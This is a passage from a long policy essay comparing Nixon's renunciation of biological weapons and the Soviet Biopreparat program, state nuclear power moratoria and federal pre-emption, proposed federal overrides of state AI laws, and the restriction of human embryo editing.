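The Vietnam War added to the criticism. American troops used tear gas to drive enemy soldiers into the open and herbicides to clear the vegetation that hid them. Many governments thought this use of tear gas violated the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The United States had not ratified the protocol. Staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and military policy, privately conceded that troops were combining the gas with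 high explosives. This went well beyond the government's announced "humanitarian and riot control" purposes.

Neither the sheep nor the tear gas had anything to do with germs, but officials and critics used one abbreviation, CBW, for chemical and biological warfare. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, wanted to keep chemical weapons as a deterrent and worried that grouping the two would turn people who hated biological weapons against both. According to Wampler's *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001), Laird asked for a review of the programs on April 30, 1969, because he expected criticism to grow. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered one in May.

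Outside pressure increased while the Pentagon's contribution was overdue. The U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the declassified papers, lists a letter in which the American ambassador to the United Nations warned that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty without a settled policy. The Soviet Union had submitted its own proposal for a ban to the General Assembly. Congress also restricted the transport, open-air testing and purchase of chemical and biological agents in a law of November 19, according to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of United States Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970).

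### What the review found

The council's staff summarized the case against biological weapons in October. A small amount of an agent could infect people across hundreds of square miles, but nobody could reliably predict or confine the effects. Because diseases take time to appear, a country might be slow to notice an attack, and retaliating in kind would be slower still. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would probably make biological weapons redundant. Milder agents, meant to disable soldiers without killing them, seemed useful only against a poorly equipped enemy that could not strike back. The staff concluded that the political drawbacks of a full arsenal were "unacceptable" and that it offered no military advantage to offset them.

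Nixon's scientific advisers had already recommended giving up biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's, had sent Kissinger studies that stressed the weapons' risks and limited usefulness. By November, every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff favored limiting the program to defensive research.

*U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni 2014) reprints the minutes of the council's decisive meeting on November 18. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that agents and delivery systems cost only $7 million a year and that being unable to respond to an attack would be a catastrophe. The plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production in 30 days, but would take two to three years to reactivate if it closed.

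Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, replied that an attack might take two weeks to become apparent and retaliation another two. Wheeler later admitted that the Joint Chiefs did not feel as strongly about biological weapons as about chemical ones, and would accept a small defensive research program. Laird then flatly denied that biological weapons deterred anyone. The chiefs had set demanding conditions for supporting the test ban, but they hardly resisted the renunciation of biological weapons.

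### Image, cost, strategy and proliferation

The records contain plenty of evidence that Nixon cared about his image. At the meeting he asked for a positive public statement presenting the decision as "an example of the right leadership". The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger brief the White House staff on it and on other achievements, to make the point that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not have managed them. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs, so it may not have seemed very important to them once the publicity was over.

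Saving money was a minor consideration at most, and Wheeler cited the program's low cost as a reason to keep it. Strategy mattered more, because it determined how much Nixon would give up by renouncing the weapons. The government reviewed its weapons in 1969 because of the criticism, and it gave up the biological ones because their military value was doubtful. The government faced similar criticism over chemical weapons and tear gas but kept both because the armed forces wanted them.

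Jonathan Tucker suggests another motive in *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He finds it plausible that American planners feared poorer countries would adopt germs as a "poor man's atomic bomb". Renunciation would then have been a deliberately misleading message that such weapons were not worth having, even though secret field trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale. Matthijs Maas warns in Verfassungsblog that people too readily assume an abandoned technology never worked, and his warning applies well to this case.

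The declassified papers support Tucker's theory only indirectly. The council's staff observed that the weapons were relatively cheap and that almost any industrial country could make them, but did not argue that renunciation would discourage others. The minutes of the November meeting record no such argument either. Officials might have avoided writing it down because a leak could spoil a bluff, but that is speculation.

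Nixon publicly justified the renunciation by citing the danger of biological weapons, which he said have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. Politics was prominent in private, whereas politicians often do the reverse and justify a safety rule with some more popular grievance. The public and private reasons were connected, because the uncontrollability that made the weapons a threat to humanity also made them unattractive to generals. The renunciation was therefore only partly a restriction adopted for reasons other than the danger to humanity.

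### What the United States gave up and what it kept

The National Security Council's formal order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), renounced all methods of biological warfare, including those using milder agents, but allowed research into "offensive aspects" of germs needed to design defenses. It also exempted tear gas and herbicides from the promise not to use chemical weapons first. The table includes the later decisions that carried out the order.

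| | Given up | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | All biological stocks, including 220 pounds of anthrax | About 30,000 tons of chemical agents, plus tear gas and herbicides |
| Facilities | The Pine Bluff plant and the army's biological laboratories at Fort Detrick, Maryland | The buildings, which the Pentagon planned to transfer to the civilian health department |
| Research | Development of new weapons, and about half of a $20 million yearly budget | Defensive research, at about $10 million a year |

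Officials knew that other countries might not believe them. The council's staff had warned in October that a defense-only policy would not be credible until the government decided what to do with Pine Bluff, the stocks and the secrecy at Fort Detrick. DuBridge wrote of a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" and urged the White House to publicize the destruction of the weapons. American and foreign journalists watched the destruction.

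The renunciation was fairly weak as a costly signal, which is a sacrifice too great for an insincere actor to make. Biological agents decay, so a government that destroys its stocks loses only what it would soon have had to replace. The United States had been replacing 16 tons of wheat rust, a crop disease, every year for $800,000. An insincere government could have destroyed its stocks publicly while keeping a few frozen cultures and continuing to employ its scientists. At the November meeting, Nixon said that some programs could move to the health department and still supply all the information the military needed.

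Closing the plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, was a more convincing step, because starting production would then take years instead of 30 days. But that delay would have mattered little if the United States had a second, secret plant, and a visit to Pine Bluff could not rule that out.

Because the weapons had little military value, giving them up did not show much willingness to make sacrifices. Their low value also made the renunciation more credible, since a government has little reason to cheat to keep a weapon it doesn't want. But this would reassure only observers who agreed that the weapons were useless, and the Soviet officers in charge of biological warfare thought the opposite.

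Nixon could not even guarantee that his own government would comply. In 1975, a Senate committee led by Frank Church revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had violated his orders by keeping a small collection of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. Officials were also confused about the new policy. In July 1970, a member of Kissinger's staff reported that nobody had clearly established whether it required any secret biological research, and cited Kissinger's own statements as evidence.

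### Toxins and the 1972 convention

The announcement did not make clear whether it covered toxins. These are poisons that living things make, such as the botulinum toxin produced by a bacterium, so they have features of both chemical and biological weapons. The American stockpile included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin. At a meeting in January 1970, Kissinger asked what a toxin was, and a navy captain explained that recent international reports classed toxins as chemicals. DuBridge agreed, because toxins cannot reproduce as germs do.

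If Nixon had followed this reasoning, the military could have kept its toxins. But the United States did not yet know how to make them without growing organisms, so production would have required the kind of biological plant it had just promised to give up. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of making toxins by either method. Nixon ruled out both in February 1970 and again allowed only defensive research.

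The renunciation also made a treaty possible. In August 1969, Britain had proposed a convention against biological weapons alone. Kissinger's briefing paper pointed out that the United States could support the British draft only if it limited its own program to defense. The Soviet Union wanted a single treaty that also covered chemical weapons, but in 1971 it accepted a separate one for biological weapons.

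Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in 1975. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, or equipment for using them as weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

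American negotiators had let a complete nuclear test ban fail over a handful of inspections a year. But they were willing to sign this treaty without any, probably because the United States had already decided to give up the weapons whatever other countries did. Inspection would also have been harder, since a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a bomb. Governments later drafted a protocol to add monitoring, but in July 2001 the George W. Bush administration refused to sign it, doubting that monitoring could work and fearing for American defensive research and companies' trade secrets.

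### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the convention while it was starting the biggest biological weapons program in history. It had worked on such weapons since the 1920s, but by the late 1960s the work was going badly. Under Stalin and Khrushchev, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded the state to suppress genetics, and Soviet biology was still far behind. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) cites a former weapons scientist who said the military command had considered closing the program.

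Two men helped to save the Soviet biological weapons program. Yuri Ovchinnikov was an ambitious chemist who advised the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest political body. He wanted his country to catch up in genetic engineering and saw that the military would pay for it. According to a defector, he wrote to the party leadership in 1970 or early 1971, arguing that weapons research needed the new methods. He supposedly remarked that the leaders would never fund ten medicines but would fully support one weapon, though Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine. His main military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing program.

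A secret Soviet order of 1971 created Biopreparat, an organization disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Its scientists tried to engineer bacteria and viruses into more effective weapons than natural strains. A program code-named Ferment was for weapons against people, and another called Ekology was for weapons against animals and plants. The Soviet effort involved five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The West did not learn how large the program was until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

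### Why Moscow doubted the American promise

Scientists who had worked in the secret laboratories told Zilinskas and his co-author, Milton Leitenberg, that they had all attended briefings at which officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, said the United States was still developing biological weapons. The officers usually said that the Americans had closed their military laboratories for show and moved the work to universities and private companies. The Soviet Union was itself using civilian institutes as cover, so the story would have seemed natural to its officials.

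In August 1972, a Soviet team of four led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, also visited former weapons buildings that the United States was turning into cancer laboratories. The conversion had hardly begun, and Petrovsky later complained that the visit had been superficial.

US intelligence may have made Soviet suspicion worse. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) describes how it fed the Soviet Union false reports of a hidden American biological weapons program, partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the Americans. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, treats this disinformation as a terrible mistake that may have strengthened Soviet belief in an American program. If so, US intelligence undermined the government's own effort to make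 its renunciation credible.

It is hard to tell how many senior officials really believed in the hidden program. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known from raw reports that the Americans had stopped. But if those reports included Polyakov's inventions, the people with the best access may have been the most misled. The Soviet documents are still secret, and the witnesses are mostly civilian scientists who had no part in top-level decisions.

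The order of events rules out some explanations for the Soviet program. Wampler suggests that revelations such as that of the CIA's hidden collection helped to motivate it, but the Senate committee exposed the collection four years after the founding of Biopreparat, so the exposure could only have confirmed an existing suspicion. The Soviet effort also did not begin as a response to Nixon's announcement. Garthoff found an archival reference to a secret decree of August 1967. He describes it as a response to the American program, which was real at the time, and says it called for matching preparations.

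### A lasting norm or an opening for a cheater

Those who credit Nixon with creating a norm can point to the convention, which over 100 countries signed and most of the rest later joined. Even the Soviet violation supports their view to some extent. Moscow kept its biological program more secret than its nuclear one because it was breaking a treaty it had publicly endorsed. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the program ended. Later Russian officials have denied that the program was ever offensive, which suggests they consider an offensive program indefensible.

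The best evidence for the norm comes from the United States. Laird's attempt to separate chemical from biological weapons did not fully protect the chemical program, and Mauroni complains that Congress kept confusing the two and held up new chemical weapons. President Reagan still persuaded Congress to restart chemical production in the 1980s, but no president restarted the biological program, even after the defectors described what the Soviet Union had built. This is partly because the military was more attached to chemical weapons, but closing the plants and signing a treaty also made it harder to return to biological ones.

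The norm against biological weapons was weakest where defensive and offensive work overlap. In 2001, someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI blamed a scientist at the army's defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick, although a later scientific review found that laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. Also in 2001, journalists reported that the Pentagon planned to engineer a deadlier anthrax for defensive studies, a plan that some officials feared might violate the Biological Weapons Convention.

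Critics reply that the United States restrained itself while its main rival cheated for some twenty years. The convention did fail to stop the most dangerous program in the world, but it is much less clear that an American arsenal would have stopped it. The Soviet leadership had ordered its preparations in 1967 because of the American program, and Ovchinnikov's case for genetic engineering depended on fear of what American scientists might do. Zilinskas thinks the renunciation may even have helped the Soviet officers who considered germ weapons pointless, though they lost the argument. Moscow would probably have done the work anyway, so hardly any of it looks like displacement.

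A better criticism is that Nixon gave away a bargaining chip. His advisers thought the United States should keep chemical weapons partly to trade for concessions. The Soviet Union feared the American biological program more than the United States valued it, so an offer to close it in exchange for inspections might have been worth trying. The Soviets would probably have refused, because they had resisted inspections even in the test ban talks, and biological inspections would have required them to open laboratories.

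The lack of inspections still matters. Russia's military biological institutes remained closed to outsiders when Zilinskas wrote in 2016, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* reports considerable uncertainty about how much of the Soviet program Russia has dismantled.

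## Nuclear power moratoria and state AI laws: when safety may not be the stated reason

Nixon gave up biological weapons partly for political reasons but publicly cited the danger. American states that want to keep out nuclear power for safety reasons have a legal reason to cite something else. Federal law leaves radiation safety to the federal government, so a state that bans new reactors will probably lose in court if its reason is fear of an accident, but it can win if its reason is that reactors might prove too expensive. Proposals to override state AI laws could also steer states away from safety rules, though in a different way.

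Courts settle these disputes by deciding whether federal law pre-empts, or displaces, the state's. The Congressional Research Service's *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power* lists three kinds of pre-emption. Express pre-emption applies when Congress writes the override into a statute. Conflict pre-emption applies when nobody could obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. Field pre-emption applies when Congress has reserved a whole subject for federal regulation, and it displaces even state rules that agree with the federal ones. Many disputes over nuclear power have been about how far that field extends.

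### California's condition for new reactors

Spent reactor fuel stays radioactive for thousands of years. Power companies kept it in pools of water beside their reactors. They had built the pools small because they expected to send the fuel away for reprocessing, but reprocessing did not develop as they had hoped. By the early 1980s about 8,000 metric tons of spent fuel had built up, and a reactor with a full pool might have to shut down.

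In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until its energy commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of the waste permanently. Rhode Island had restricted construction two years earlier, and other states followed. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) names the lack of a federal waste site as a primary reason for these moratoria, along with safety, cost overruns and public opposition. A stricter California ballot initiative, Proposition 15, would have had the state itself judge whether a disposal method was safe, but it failed.

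Two utilities sued in 1978. A trial court struck down California's moratorium, and an appeals court restored it. In 1983, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for California in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Development Commission*. The ruling surprised many observers, according to *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983).

Justice Byron White's opinion started from the division of authority that Congress set up in 1954, under which the federal government controls reactor safety and the states decide whether they need more electricity, what kind of plant should supply it and what customers pay. A 1959 amendment confirmed that states could still regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". White concluded that a state moratorium grounded in safety would enter the field reserved to the federal government, even if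 it did not conflict with any specific federal rule.

California therefore needed a reason other than safety, and the legislative committee that proposed the law had recorded one. It had reported that the waste problem was "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". Without a place to send the waste, storage costs could rise unpredictably and reactors might have to close. The law also required only that a federally approved method of disposing of the waste exist, and left federal officials to decide whether it was safe.

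The utilities objected that the law did not mention cost, so even a ruinously expensive disposal method would have lifted the moratorium. White answered that nobody could estimate the cost until the government had chosen a method. The utilities also pointed out that Proposition 15 and several companion laws were plainly about safety. White replied that those measures were not before the court.

He then declined to look for California's true motive because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, so a legislature may have no single motive. He also considered the search pointless because the state could already have stopped every new plant by refusing permits one at a time on economic grounds. The court accepted the state's "avowed economic purpose".

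The utilities also argued that the moratorium conflicted with federal policy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, had decided that licensing could continue while the waste problem remained unsolved. White read this as a finding that new plants were safe, not that they were a good investment, and said a utility could obey both governments by not building one. They also pointed to Congress's aim of promoting nuclear power. White answered that Congress did not want to promote it "at all costs", and that it could take away the states' authority over electricity if they were misusing it.

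Justices Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but thought a state should be free to ban reactors out of fear of a meltdown. In their view, the NRC decides how companies build and run a plant, while the state decides whether to have one. The NRC does not compare nuclear power with the alternatives, so if states could not weigh the dangers when making that decision, nobody would, and the choice would fall to the utility that wanted to build.

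California's economic reason was plausible, since full spent-fuel pools threatened to close reactors. But the ruling also meant that a legislature worried about safety could ban new reactors if it built a record supporting an economic reason. The ban blocked the same reactors as a safety ban would have, but the stated reason changed the condition for lifting it. California would have had to accept any federally approved disposal method, even one its own experts thought dangerous. And because the federal government has never opened a permanent repository for spent fuel, the ban would apply even to a new reactor design that could not melt down.

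### Another word for safety

Vermont tried to follow California's example and failed. Its legislature wanted a say in whether the Vermont Yankee reactor could keep running. VTDigger, a local news site, reports that when the chair of the state senate's finance committee heard that federal law ruled out regulation on safety grounds, she said, "let's find another word for safety". In *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee v. Shumlin* (2013), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that federal law pre-empted two of the state's acts. Judge Christopher Droney found a consistent effort to obscure the record with statements that legislators thought would satisfy the 1983 ruling, and one of his colleagues joined him "reluctantly".

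Calling a law economic does not always protect it. The Vermont legislators lost partly because recordings showed them choosing that label, and more careful legislators might have won.

The Supreme Court returned to the question of motive in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019). Virginia had banned uranium mining in the early 1980s, soon after the discovery of a 119-million-pound deposit, the largest known in the country. Federal law does not regulate uranium mining on private land, but it regulates milling, which extracts the uranium from crushed ore, and the storage of tailings, the radioactive sand left over. The mining company claimed that Virginia's real aim was to prevent milling and tailings storage. The state did not dispute this for the purposes of the appeal.

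The company lost in the U.S. Supreme Court by six votes to three, but the justices took three positions and no opinion had a majority.

| Opinion | When judges should examine a state's purpose | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Gorsuch, with Clarence Thomas and Brett Kavanaugh | Almost never, unless Congress clearly requires it | Pre-emption depends on what a state did, and hunting for motives encourages "secrecy and subterfuge" |
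| Ruth Bader Ginsburg, with Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan | When the state restricts something that federal law regulates, such as building a reactor | Congress left private mining to the states, so their reasons for banning it are irrelevant |
| John Roberts, with Stephen Breyer and Samuel Alito, dissenting | Whenever a state may be using a power it has to regulate something it may not | Otherwise a state can evade federal law if it isn't "boneheaded enough" to admit its purpose |

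Gorsuch imagined lawyers questioning legislators under oath, and judges upholding a law in one state while striking down an identical law in another. He also asked how many members must share a forbidden motive before it can be attributed to the whole legislature. Roberts answered with the example of Utah, which had tried to keep out a nuclear facility by restricting the police, fire and garbage services available to it and by removing its shareholders' protection from liability. A federal court had struck those measures down in 2004, and Roberts thought his colleagues had no answer for such a case.

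Roberts and Gorsuch each thought the other's rule would encourage concealment, and both had a point. Legislators learn to hide their reasons if judges examine motives, as they tried to do in Vermont. If judges examine only the activity being regulated, legislators can speak frankly but may regulate a related activity instead of the one that worries them. This is worse for safety than concealing motives, because it changes what the rule restricts. Ginsburg noted that Virginia's mining ban would not prevent a company from milling North Carolina ore in Virginia and leaving the tailings there.

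The decision left the 1983 test in place for reactors, so a state that bans new ones still needs a reason other than radiation safety. SCOTUSblog, which covers the Supreme Court, predicted further disputes over legislative purpose in many other areas of law.

### What restricting nuclear power did

The state moratoria had some effect on construction. The trial court in the California case found that the utilities would revive their nuclear plans if the restrictions were lifted. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, one of them, Pacific Gas & Electric, had spent at least $10 million before it notified the state that it intended to apply. A new plant took 12 to 14 years to plan and build, and few companies would risk that much money hoping that a waste site would be ready in time.

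Some of the demand for nuclear power moved elsewhere. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*, an industry account, Rhode Island requires its legislature's approval for a new plant but can still buy nuclear electricity from its neighbors. The Department of Energy reports that Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia repealed their restrictions between 2016 and 2022. Minnesota, Oregon and Massachusetts are among the states that kept theirs.

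Federal safety rules probably had the larger effect on cost. Korzekwa of AI Impacts estimated that safety oversight had made American plants ten times as expensive to build. In Korzekwa's account, the industry began losing chances to learn in about 1970, when regulation and public opposition started to reduce the number of plants and prevent small experiments with new designs. The first state moratorium came in 1974, so the moratoria cannot have started this change, though they may have prolonged it. The tenfold figure is hard to verify because it depends on a guess at what plants would have cost under looser rules.

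When a country closes nuclear reactors, the harm to health depends on what replaces them. Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity within a few years of the 2011 Fukushima accident. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records from power plants to estimate how each would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They estimated that the closures cost society 3 to 8 billion euros a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier draft of the paper estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year.

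Germany closed reactors that were already running and had coal plants ready to replace them, so the harm came quickly. A ban on new reactors does harm more slowly, and less of it if the state builds gas plants or wind farms instead. But the German deaths resulted from a policy that its supporters defended as a safety measure. Jarvis and his colleagues concluded that policymakers would have to considerably overestimate the risk of accidents to think the closures worthwhile.

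Someone worried about catastrophic risk might accept the drawbacks of a nuclear moratorium if fewer reactors meant fewer countries with nuclear weapons. Civil programs train nuclear engineers, and the plants that enrich or reprocess reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. But in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), the political scientist Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programs had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons.

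Miller agreed that a nuclear energy program makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argued that it also has political effects that work against building one. Other governments watch a country with reactors more closely, so they are more likely to discover a secret weapons program. A country that depends on imported fuel and equipment also has more to lose from sanctions. These findings concern national programs, so they don't rule out a danger from particular technologies such as enrichment.

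The American moratoria are a poor test of the connection between nuclear power and nuclear weapons. California's 1976 law did almost nothing to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons, because the United States already had thousands of warheads and a reactor in California would not have helped another country build one.

### What federal proposals on AI would override

States have become the main source of AI regulation in the United States. The technology trade group CCIA counted 131 AI bills enacted by states in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The industry complains that companies will face fifty sets of rules, which small firms can least afford to follow. The White House and some members of Congress have tried several times to limit states' power to regulate AI.

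The table compares the main attempts. Its details come from the same article, from the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), and from two other pieces in the trade publication Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

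| Measure | What it would override | What it would leave to states | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | State AI laws, for ten years | In a late revision, child safety and general laws, with conditions | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Nothing directly; it sends federal lawyers to challenge state laws and denies some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones | Its request for a federal law excludes child safety, data center infrastructure and state purchasing | In effect, but an order is not a statute |
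| White House framework, March 2026 | Rules on AI development, penalties for what others do with a developer's product, and undue burdens on lawful use | General laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud; zoning of data centers; state purchasing | A recommendation to Congress |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Rules on how companies build AI, for three years | Rules on how people use it | A discussion draft |
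| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | General laws; rules for businesses and people using AI; protection of minors; state purchasing | A bill in the House, which one sponsor is rewriting |

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law that generally overrides state AI laws. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, proposed a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as pre-empted where it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that the agency has no power to pre-empt state law. The president cannot repeal a state law by order. Federal lawyers can ask a court to strike one down, but they must persuade a judge that the Constitution or an existing statute requires it.

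Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take over in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Representative Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. This is called floor pre-emption because the federal law sets a minimum that states can exceed.

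Federal pressure has nevertheless had effects, even without a statute. Colorado replaced its AI law in May, before any court had ruled on challenges by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The privacy center said the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed to the change, since the governor had wanted to weaken the law well before they were filed.

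Utah is a clearer example. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill, HB 286, for the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and publish child protection plans for popular chatbots that children might use. A house committee approved the bill without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the senate.

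### Why the exemptions matter

The test for state nuclear laws depends mainly on the state's purpose, while the AI proposals depend mainly on which activity a state regulates and whom the rule binds. Under those proposals, a legislature therefore could not save a law on audits of powerful models by describing it as consumer protection, and would have to regulate something else instead.

The exempt subjects are mostly those that already have the most public support, such as child safety, fraud and local control over data centers. Rules aimed at severe harms are the most at risk. Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a letter from unions, consumer advocates and others, notes that the draft's supporters presented it mainly as a replacement for the California, New York and Illinois transparency laws for the most advanced models. A state legislator with limited time has a reason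 to choose a bill on chatbots and children over one on biological weapons.

Even the exempt rules may be blocked. A coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) objected that the revised Senate moratorium protected child safety laws only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A law written to address AI burdens AI by design, so the exemption might have covered very little. Opponents of the 2026 draft warned that a company could call almost any rule about a model's behavior a rule about development, because developers prevent dangerous answers largely by training the model differently. A state with a small budget might stop defending its rule before a court decided.

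Child safety rules for chatbots could also help with larger dangers. If a state requires chatbots to refuse to encourage suicide, developers have to improve their methods for making models refuse, and some of those methods also apply to questions about weapons. But a child safety rule covers only products that children might use. It would not have applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners, and it would not apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research.

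Some states would favor these subjects even without a federal proposal. Message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues suggested that voters respond more to harm to children than to human extinction. States also have a constitutional reason for caution. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that states may police harmful uses within their borders but risk violating the Constitution if they impose heavy costs on developers elsewhere. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in AI companies, and concede that the doctrine's limits are unclear. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though it affected farmers in other states.

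It might not matter if states kept to child safety and fraud, provided that the federal government dealt with catastrophic risk. Fiefia favors roughly this arrangement. At a panel on December 1, he said that states should keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while federal law addresses catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But he opposed a three-year freeze on state rules and said that Congress had failed to act.

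The June draft would have replaced the state duties with federal ones. It defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or autonomous action. The largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and undergo independent audits every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Critics said that none of this would require a company to make its product safe or to keep a dangerous one off the market.

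The March framework is more worrying, because it would bar states from regulating AI development and put no comparable federal regulation in its place. The Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) lists the framework's principles, which concern children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education. Blackmun feared that neither the state nor the federal government would weigh the dangers of nuclear power, but the NRC at least inspected California's reactors and could refuse to license them, whereas no federal agency has that authority over AI models.

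For now, states face limited pressure to avoid regulating the most dangerous models openly. They can still do so, and some have. The Democrats' victory makes a law like the March framework less likely, and a federal minimum standard that states could exceed would remove much of their reason to avoid the subject. Fiefia, who won a seat in the Utah senate in November, plans to bring his bill back in 2027. The FRONTIER Act as first written could override the bill's core requirements but leave its child protection plan in place.

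## Abortion politics and the editing of human embryos

Opponents of abortion in the US Congress who helped restrict the editing of human embryos said openly that an embryo deserves protection. They had no legal reason to hide their motives, unlike California's legislators, who had a legal reason to justify their nuclear moratorium by cost instead of safety. The belief that embryos deserve protection led to two provisions in yearly spending laws. One withholds federal money from research that destroys embryos, and the other stops the FDA from considering any trial that would use genetically altered embryos to produce children.

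### What heritable editing could do

Gene editing changes the DNA in living cells. Doctors already use it on patients' blood and liver cells, and the patients' children don't inherit those changes. An edit to a newly fertilized egg can reach every cell of the future person, including the eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit it. Biologists call this heritable or germline editing.

Supporters of embryo editing want to prevent inherited diseases such as Tay-Sachs, which kills young children. According to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*, the scientist Lucas Harrington estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, while gene therapies for patients often cost millions. But parents who use in vitro fertilization (IVF) can already test their embryos and choose one without the disease, so editing would mainly help couples who produce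 too few healthy embryos. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a woman whose family carries a mutation that causes colorectal cancer. She and her husband got one healthy embryo from repeated IVF, and she lost the pregnancy.

The most immediate danger is a mistake that descendants inherit. The standard editing tool, CRISPR-Cas9, cuts both strands of the DNA, and in embryos this has caused large unintended changes, possibly including the loss of a whole chromosome. A newer method, base editing, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. In June 2026, teams led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University and Kathy Niakan at Cambridge published results from base editing in human embryos. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reported that both teams found a lower risk of chromosome damage, but also some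 edits in the wrong places and some embryos in which only some cells had the intended edit. Laurie Zoloth, an ethicist at the University of Chicago, pointed out that nobody can test the method in a pregnancy without producing a child.

Other objections would remain even if editing became perfectly safe. Ellen Wright Clayton, a professor of law and health policy at Vanderbilt University, told Hurt (2026), in *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks*, that she expects only the wealthy would get it. She was comparing it with treatments that cost two to four million dollars a person, so her argument is weaker if Harrington's estimate is right, although IVF is itself expensive. Critics also expect parents to move from preventing disease to choosing traits. Companies already screen embryos for height and IQ, and if many parents edited for such traits, others might feel they had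 to follow. These harms would build up over generations instead of killing many people at once, but they would be hard to undo.

### The Dickey-Wicker amendment

In September 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service, a panel at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, recommended federal support for some experiments on embryos. People who believe that an embryo has the moral status of a person objected that taxpayers would be paying for killing.

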